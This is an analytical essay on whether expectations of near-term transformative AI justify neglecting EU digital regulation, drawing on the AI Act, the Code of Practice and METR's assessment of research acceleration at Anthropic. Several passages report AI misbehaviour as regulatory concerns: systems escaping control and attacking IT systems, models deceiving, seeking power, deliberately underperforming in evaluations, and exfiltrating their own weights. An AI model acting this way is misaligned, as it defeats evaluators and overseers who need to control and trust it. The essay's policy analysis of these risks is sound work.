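# Do short AI timelines justify neglecting present-day AI regulation?

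## The argument for neglecting present-day regulation

Governments have begun to regulate current uses of artificial intelligence, such as chatbots, recommendation feeds, hiring tools and image generators. The European Union has gone further than most, with the AI Act and a set of laws on online platforms. Meanwhile, many researchers and company leaders expect AI that could transform civilisation, some of them within a few years. Some people who share that expectation conclude that work on today's rules is a poor use of talent and money. Others reply that AI's present harms deserve the effort, whatever comes later. The dispute has reached the regulators. *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, an article from the regulatory news service MLex, presents effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) as one of the camps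 competing to decide which risks come first as core parts of the AI Act near enforcement.

Imagine an official at the European Commission, the EU's executive, who splits her week between rules for large online platforms and rules for AI. She is drafting guidance on sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a report on how far AI has sped up research inside the AI company Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that many people rethink their forecasts in response, though many others remain sceptical. After reading the report, the official believes that AI may transform the world within three years. Her guidance will take effect in two years, and she wonders whether to finish it or resign.

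*Transformative AI* is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress, or by being able to take over from humanity if it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. The threshold is blurry, and people may argue for years about whether AI has crossed it, but it matters for planning because a plan that takes effect afterwards may be designed for a world that no longer exists. Many writers instead discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they usually define by the share of human work it can do. The two concepts are similar, but a forecast for one is not necessarily a forecast for the other.

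A person's *AI timelines* are her probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. Timelines are short when much of the probability falls within about five years. Someone with short timelines can still think that transformative AI may arrive much later. The official, for example, could put 30% on the next three years and 20% on the years after 2045.

*Mundane risks* are harms that AI already causes or could cause in ordinary use, such as fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes. They are called mundane to distinguish them from catastrophes caused by far more capable systems, not because they are trivial to the people who suffer them. *Near-term regulatory work* means drafting, implementing or enforcing rules for AI systems and digital services that exist now, which is the official's job.

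### The six premises

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, makes a current version of the case. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, about a week after the METR report. Jurkovic expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, perhaps by early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic argues that if the leading company fails to make its systems safe in time, there is a substantial chance that only a pause or a sharp slowdown within six to twelve months would avert catastrophe. In Jurkovic's view, most people in nontechnical AI safety roles are doing work that is unlikely to produce results in that window, and they should switch to pressing the AI companies directly, to lobbying California or, if a major incident occurs in the next six months, to lobbying Washington.

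EU regulation is not among the three options, but two of them are attempts to get governments to act. The argument therefore doesn't oppose regulation in general. It objects to which rules are being pursued, where, and how soon.

Applied to the official's kind of work, the full argument has six premises:

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive soon.
2. Near-term regulatory work mostly pays off later than that.
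3. Effort aimed at early arrival has more leverage, meaning more expected impact per unit of effort if that timeline turns out to be the true one.
4. Near-term regulatory work has little influence on the developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.
5. The present harms it prevents are small beside the stakes of the transition to transformative AI.
6. The people and money could do better elsewhere.

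Therefore, people should neglect near-term regulatory work.

Jurkovic's post relies mainly on the claims that transformative AI will arrive early, that some work pays off slowly, and that there are better options elsewhere. Applying this argument to the official requires further premises, because the official's work could do good in two ways. It could make the arrival of transformative AI go better, or it could protect people from deepfakes and fraud in the meantime. If the work pays off too late and barely affects the developers, it does little for the transition. If present harms are small compared with the stakes of the transition, protecting people in the meantime does not make up for that.

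The argument depends on the stakes as well as the forecast, although people mostly dispute the forecast. Suppose an official would gain five units of good by moving from present-day regulation to other work if transformative AI comes early, and lose one unit if it comes late. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit and the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she should move even though she thinks early arrival is unlikely. If she would instead gain one unit or lose two, she should stay even at 60%, since 0.6 × 1 is less than 0.4 × 2. These numbers are invented. In general, if *p* is the probability of early arrival, *G* is the gain from moving if AI comes early and *L* is the loss if it comes late, moving is better when *p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

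Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, likewise separates the probability of a scenario from the impact of effort within it. People who think short timelines offer more leverage usually give two reasons: fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought accepts both reasons but rejects the general claim. On its estimates, researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may do best to focus on short timelines when working to prevent a takeover. Funders, who need time to spend large sums well, have more leverage if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035. The premise that short timelines offer more leverage could therefore hold for a government official but not for a foundation that funds an advocacy group.

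Another argument for neglect is the *payoff lag*, the time between starting a piece of work and its first effect on the world. This lag is long in EU law, and it can grow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, mainly gave Brussels more time. Jurkovic (2024), in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, argues that only what has to happen before AGI matters, because AGI can do the rest, and that bets on AGI arriving late should get less weight. This assumes that AGI's arrival will go well and that AGI will then do the remaining work, which is a large part of what is in doubt.

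The relevant lag is also the time remaining, not the total time from the beginning. A law may have taken five years to write, but if it applies from next month, the person who enforces it has only weeks to wait. Someone who starts on a new proposal today has much longer to wait. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept that if AGI comes within one to four years, events may overtake much of the institutional preparation they describe. They call this "an argument for urgency" and deny that it is an argument against preparing.

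The official in Brussels may have little influence on frontier developers, since most are American and the official cannot tell them what to build. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also reports criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of its AI Act enforcement. But in *More EAs should consider working for the EU* ("EAs" are effective altruists), current and former Commission staff say that even fairly junior officials can make highly influential decisions, such as what kind of evaluation frontier AI companies have to run. If they are right, the premise may hold for the half of the official's week spent on platforms but not for the half spent on AI.

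The comparison with the stakes of the transition is harder to make precise. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) offers a principle that seems to support it, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. With eight billion lives at risk, even a small probability is too high to ignore. This principle can help a society decide which risks to watch, but it does not settle how one official should spend an hour, because the size of a disaster has to be multiplied by the difference her hour makes to its probability. An hour that cuts the risk of human extinction by one part in a trillion saves, in expectation, less than a hundredth of a life among people now alive, while one that cuts it by one part in a billion saves eight. Counting future generations would increase both figures enormously. Price wants the same community to work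 on short-term and long-term risks together.

Finally, the argument requires that people who leave present-day regulation have more useful work to move to. Jurkovic's three options call for contacts in AI companies, Sacramento or Washington, which a specialist in platform regulation in Brussels may not have. The 2024 post left "The AI Safety Community" off its list of important players on the grounds that outsiders without much money, standing or other capital would have little leverage. One reader asked why, if AGI was so close, the outcome was not already settled. Jurkovic replied that policy has high leverage and can absorb many more people, and that each newcomer adds proportionally more because the total effort is small. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts that policy work can still matter, but it is less help to an official who already works in policy and would become an outsider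 by resigning.

### Three meanings of "neglect"

The conclusion could mean that nobody should do near-term regulatory work, that governments and funders should put less into it at the margin, or that this official should leave. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The claim that nobody should do the work implies that even the first enforcement officer, who takes on the worst cases of fraud and abuse, would do more good elsewhere. That would be true only if the work had almost no influence on developers, present harms were nearly negligible by comparison, and the alternatives could absorb everyone who left without running out of useful things for them to do. Jurkovic does not go this far and advises only people who already work on AI safety. They are a small group in Brussels. *More EAs should consider working for the EU* gives a guess of roughly two dozen people close to effective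 altruism in the EU institutions. The Commission alone employs about 32,000 people, so regulation would continue even if all two dozen resigned.

The case for doing less at the margin concerns the next euro or the next post. Someone can accept it and still think the work as a whole is worth many times its cost. Enforcement against deepfakes, for example, may prevent a great deal of harm even if a tenth lawyer working on it would add very little. A funder needs to know what the latest additions achieved and what the same resources would achieve in another field. The answer can differ for money and for people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes the staffing problems at the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The jobs require very niche expertise, and candidates need European citizenship and a willingness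 to live in Brussels. An office like that may gain little from an extra million euros but a lot from one more qualified person.

Whether the official herself should leave depends on who would replace her. She should compare how much more she would achieve in her post than her successor would with how much more she would achieve in a new job than the next-best candidate would. The Commission staff report that most Commission jobs have fairly low impact and a few have a great deal. Impact depends mostly on the unit a person works in and surprisingly little on seniority. In some posts, an official has almost sole say over whole chapters of a draft law.

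If she left, someone else would probably fill her post, because many people want to work for the EU. By the same staff's figures, around 25,000 people applied in the 2019 entry competition for 147 places on the list from which the institutions recruit, and the 2026 round offered 1,490 places. The staff argue that her replacement would likely have very different values from a person who joined to do the most good, in which case most of her contribution would be lost. This is their own judgement rather than a measurement, and they were writing to recruit.

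Whether regulation needs more people and whether she should work in it are separate questions. Regulators might need more people, and she might still be right to leave because a safety team at an AI company trusts her. Or too many people might be working on platform rules, and she might still be right to stay because her unit is the only one that decides which tests a frontier developer runs.

### The opposite error

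The opposite mistake is to ignore early arrival because it is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also find it credible that it won't erupt, so the mayor feels free to act as if it won't. This is reckless, even though the volcano probably won't erupt.

Ord said in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that broad uncertainty does not justify choosing whichever timeline is most convenient. His own median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, but he cannot rule it out within nine months. Waiting for forecasters to agree does not help either, since the evidence that settles the question may arrive at the same time as transformative AI.

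An institution can easily make the mistake of dismissing warnings about short AI timelines. *Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, follows Caroline Dubois, a fictional European Commission official who works on digital trade. At a dinner party in San Francisco, she hears that AGI is two or three years away. Back in Brussels, she says nothing to her director because the claim would sound insane in a Commission conference room. Months later, she mentions the pace of AI progress at a meeting. Someone asks for peer-reviewed studies, and the discussion moves on. That is a reasonable question for a civil servant to ask, but it sets the standard of proof without regard to the consequences if the warning is correct.

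Price brings that charge against the journal *Nature*, which in a 2023 editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than taking a false alarm seriously, so Price thinks the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to set the risk aside. He compares the case to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches.

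A group can choose to work on present harms without believing that AGI cannot arrive early. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sets out the position of a European advocacy group that takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus and concentrates its own work on present and near-future problems. A government that plans as if early arrival were impossible, however, makes the same mistake as the mayor.

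The volcano example also counts against an official who wants to drop everything else. A 20% chance of eruption leaves an 80% chance that the town will still be there next year and need clean water, so a mayor who sells the waterworks to pay for evacuation buses is also gambling. *AI preparedness*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns European policymakers that betting heavily on one course of AI development risks leaving them unprepared for the others. Ord advises governments to hedge against early arrival while also building the institutions and treaties that may take many years.

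## What counts as near-term regulation

The definition of near-term regulatory work specifies only the age of the technology. The argument for neglecting this work depends on how long the technology's effects last, how bad they could become and which companies the rules bind, none of which the definition specifies.

### Four dimensions of "near-term"

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) examines how researchers in AI ethics and policy used the words "near-term" and "long-term". Different researchers meant different things by them, and some defined "near-term" by one standard and "long-term" by another. The paper separates four dimensions, each of which is a spectrum. *Capabilities* are how advanced the AI is, from today's systems to far more powerful ones. *Impacts* are how far into the future the effects on society reach. *Certainty* is how well people understand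 a problem, from harms already on record to speculative ones. *Extremity* is how much priority someone gives to harms that may be enormous, rather than working on harms of every size.

If the software an employer uses today to sort job applications ranks women below equally qualified men, some women immediately miss out on interviews. But the effects can also last, because a woman who misses her first job may earn less for decades, and the software's choices enter the employment records used to train later software. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the general possibility that injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality. They pose it as a research question that people may be neglecting, not as a finding.

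A risk can also be extreme without being very uncertain. In 2020, working on the largest risks from AI mostly meant accepting a good deal of speculation, and critics objected to that. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Six years later, part of the risk has been documented. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders about incidents in which AI systems escaped human control and attacked European IT systems. Such an attack involves current capabilities and has immediate effects, but the same failure in a stronger system could be catastrophic.

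People who mix up the dimensions tend to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey to argue that superhuman AI was no threat, since experts did not expect it soon. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument did not rely on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk in advance. Someone with short timelines can make the reverse mistake by showing that transformative AI is near and then treating the value of present-day rules as settled.

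The four dimensions describe the problem a rule addresses. They do not cover how long the rule takes to produce benefits or who must follow it, and both vary across EU laws.

### What the EU's digital rules govern

The AI Act distinguishes a *model*, which is the trained network itself, from a *system*, which is a product that someone builds on it. ChatGPT is a system, for example, and GPT-6 is a model. A *provider* develops a model or system and puts it on the market. A *deployer* uses a system in its own work, as a bank does when it uses one to score loan applicants.

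| Rules | What they govern | An example of a duty | Who enforces them | Do they reach frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data | Assess the risks to people before handling their data in high-risk ways | National data protection authorities | Yes, when they handle personal data |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Online platforms and search engines | The largest services must assess and reduce the risks they create | The Commission for the largest services, mostly national authorities for the rest | Yes, if they run a large enough service |
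| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Dominant "gatekeeper" firms | Report every year on consumer profiling | The Commission | Only those that are also gatekeepers |
| AI Act: prohibited practices | Nine banned uses of AI | Do not offer apps that make fake nude images of real people | National authorities, or the AI Office for some products | Yes, if their products lack safeguards |
| AI Act: high-risk uses | AI in hiring, credit, education and similar areas | Some deployers must assess effects on fundamental rights | National authorities, or the AI Office for some products | Mostly not, unless they sell a system for such a use |
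| AI Act: transparency | Chatbots and synthetic media | Mark AI-generated content | National authorities, or the AI Office for some products | Yes |
| AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models | Evaluate the model and reduce large-scale risks | The AI Office | Yes, directly |

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of ChatGPT's search users at 159.1 million. OpenAI must now assess and mitigate the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish transparency reports. It had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legislators drafted the DSA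 before ChatGPT existed, and Vermeulen and Lemoine take the designation as confirmation that the law can cover services its drafters had never seen. The designation shows that rules written for today's technology can still apply to what comes later.

The DMA, by contrast, applies to gatekeepers, firms whose services many businesses need to reach their customers. Digital Watch's *EU Commission seeks public feedback on consumer profiling reporting template* describes the annual reports in which these firms must explain how they profile consumers. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are gatekeepers and also build AI models, but they became gatekeepers because of services such as search engines, marketplaces and operating systems.

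The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The newest prohibition, in effect since the start of December 2026, bans AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers not only small "nudifier" apps but any system from which users could foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images because it lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. A frontier developer's image generator could fit that description. If the official's guidance on sexual deepfakes interprets this ban, she is already writing rules for frontier developers.

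The high-risk rules, by contrast, mostly apply to other companies. They cover uses such as CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring, and the duties fall on whoever provides or deploys the system. National authorities enforce most rules on AI systems. But according to Orrick, the 2026 amendment made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large platforms and search engines. The same office can therefore check whether a chatbot marks its images as artificial and whether its underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

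A law can apply to a frontier developer without covering its most dangerous work. For example, an auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can examine how ChatGPT's search function handles illegal content, but the DSA gives the auditor no general authority over how OpenAI protects its models from theft. That protection falls under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### Which models carry systemic risk

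All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The legal definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, limits systemic risk to dangers that are specific to "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale and can significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are roughly those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

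Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law starts with training compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, current to July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

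The proxy can miss capable models and catch unremarkable ones. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same capabilities by two-thirds each year (an invented figure). A model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations today would need about 2.2 × 10²⁴ in two years, putting it well below the threshold even though it would be just as capable. As computing power gets cheaper, many unremarkable models will also cross the threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. Recital 111 of the law, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware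 improve.

Once a model qualifies, its provider has four main duties, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against digital and physical attack.

### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

The law states these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. The duties are mandatory, but signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

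The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* begins with a framework in which each signatory explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, the signatory defines tiers of measurable capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate may be a probability distribution. Signatories must therefore give the AI Office something close to an AI timeline for each of these risks.

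Before releasing a model in the EU, the company identifies the risks, evaluates the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and, where necessary, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and then repeat the assessment.

The chapter's appendix, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control includes models that deceive people, seek power or improve AI on their own, which is similar to the catastrophe that leads people with short timelines to dismiss EU regulation. Companies must also consult a longer list of possible risks, including discrimination,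 invasions of privacy and sexual images made without consent, so even the rules for the most advanced models include mundane risks.

The appendix requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an already accepted model or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

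The company normally sends the AI Office the results in a Model Report by the day of release. Samwald and colleagues require the company to justify its decision to proceed and to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine the model's behaviour as well as its scores. The company must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI to do so. It must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

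These deadlines depend on release. A company that keeps its best model for its own research must still run lighter tests during development and report serious incidents, but the Code sets no date by which it must deliver a full report on that model. People who expect short timelines worry especially about such models, because they could greatly accelerate AI research inside a company before any customer sees them.

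Each company must name the attackers its security is meant to keep out. These must include insiders and hostile groups outside government. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the glossary defines such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include AI models that might copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) off the company's servers. Companies must encrypt the weights, limit who can reach them and isolate the models from other systems. Each company decides whether to plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could bring far more people and money. The security commitment does not apply to a model weaker than one anybody can download.

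The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model exfiltrating its own weights), ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. These reports go to the AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems generally report to national authorities instead, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

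The chapter even covers how companies are organised. At large companies that follow its standard route, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) added a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

Companies still define the tiers, run most of the tests and decide which risks are acceptable. The open letter that Uuk summarises objects that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has had the legal power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

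### Three jobs in Brussels

It therefore makes little sense to support or neglect "EU digital regulation" as a whole. Even if work on hiring algorithms takes effect too late, binds the wrong companies and prevents harms that are small compared with an AI takeover, those objections would not automatically apply to an official who checks whether a new model can hide its abilities from testers. A critic would need separate evidence that her work also comes too late or fails to change what developers do.

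Three people serve here as examples of those who do near-term regulatory work. The first drafts the questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments. The AI Office published a draft on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and deployers will have to use the final version from December 2027. These deployers will mainly be public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. For example, a city that buys software to help decide who receives housing benefit would have to complete the questionnaire before using the software. The European Commission's *Article 27* text requires the city to describe how, when and how often it will use the system, whom the system could affect, what harms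 those people face, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong.

The drafter's work concerns current technology and fairly well-understood harms, though a family that wrongly loses its benefits may feel the effects for years. It barely touches frontier developers, since the city fills in the form. The drafter also had earlier work to build on. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already proposed key elements for a template. The argument for neglect is most plausible here, but public bodies across the EU will have to answer the same questions, so one well-chosen question could improve many decisions.

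The second person enforces the DSA, and for her the answer depends on which company she deals with. The Commission designated the gaming platform Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT. She may protect many children by working on Roblox but have no influence on frontier AI. If she moved to the ChatGPT file, she would question OpenAI about the risks of its best-known product, with the same job title and under the same law. Even then, a model that OpenAI uses only for internal research would fall outside her work. The DSA also uses the term "systemic risks", but for dangers that arise from a service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

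The third person evaluates frontier models at the AI Office. Her work counts as near-term because the models exist now, and it may be over in weeks. But the dangers she looks for include loss of control and help with biological weapons, and she deals with the companies building the most advanced AI. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years has more reason to want this job done well than someone who expects it in thirty. Her findings may or may not change what the companies do, but the fact that her work concerns present-day AI is not enough reason to dismiss it.

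The same office handles both the questionnaire and the model evaluations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office to have 200 people implementing the AI Act, 100 of them in its AI safety unit. A manager there who expects short timelines could respond by moving a post from questionnaires to evaluations, without anyone leaving regulation. However, a lawyer who is good at drafting questionnaires may not be able to test a model for hidden abilities.

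## How soon transformative AI may arrive

The argument for neglecting present-day regulation starts from a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. People tend to report such forecasts as a single year, which leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

### Why one date is not enough

In March 2026, Ord illustrated the problem with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress. Kokotajlo predicted when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year in his distribution, its *mode*, was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His *median*, the date by which he thought arrival was as likely as not, was 2030. His *80% interval* ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance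 of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

The median is later than the mode, the single most likely year, because transformative AI cannot arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now. The probability peaks in the next few years and then declines slowly. People have already confused the two figures. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and many news outlets reported the year as a firm prediction. The authors later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

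Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within the next five years.

Ord thinks most people should have a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree so much. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that she sees the matter more clearly than nearly everyone who disagrees with her. Ord finds that hard to justify when the others come from many fields and hold evidence that no single person can judge.

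The experts also disagree less than their medians suggest. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their ranges were wide and overlapped a good deal. Some of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. If one person warns that AI could transform the world in three years and another replies that ten to twenty years is more likely, both may be right.

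Ord's argument is weaker if one side has evidence that the other hasn't seen. That was arguably the situation when he wrote, since only staff at AI companies could watch unreleased models do research. In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic gave outsiders a partial view.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

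The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That confidence interval assumes that METR's method of analysis is correct. With other methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The benchmarks are becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score, and METR is unsure how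 closely they track real-world ability.

Faster progress does not by itself mean that AI is speeding up AI research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the *current* acceleration, while other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life". In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

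Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even if outsiders could see it, they might not be able to confirm the figure, because METR found that much of the material had several plausible interpretations.

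### Two readings of the acceleration

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In her model, AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms used to supply half of the total, they would have to improve three times as fast to double it, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast.

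Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which leads Cotra to estimate that Anthropic's researchers are sped up perhaps tenfold, as if they lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

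The result depends heavily on the assumed speed-up in overall progress. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's estimate with all developers included, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour would have to increase about 3.2-fold instead of ninefold. Anthropic's researchers would still be working much faster, but they would be much further from full automation.

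The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the writer points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with the speedup at the time, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why the same change in training, reaching Anthropic a year later, couldn't explain it.

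The explanation fits METR's view that other factors helped to start the acceleration, but not its guess about what sustains it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI) uses Anthropic's unreleased models to rule out a different sceptical account, in which progress jumped once when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and then returned to its old pace. Public models alone could fit that account, but the unreleased models have improved too fast for it. Nostalgebraist also thinks the faster pace has lasted, however, so the unreleased models' scores can't show whether AI or a new training method is responsible. The evidence that might show this is in the redacted part of METR's assessment.

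The cause of the acceleration matters because a training method gives one increase in speed, while AI that speeds up research may produce better AI, which speeds up research again. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds this way, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### From a faster pace to a date

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, about what one gets by attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure to AI. They use this estimate to forecast when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, meaning AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

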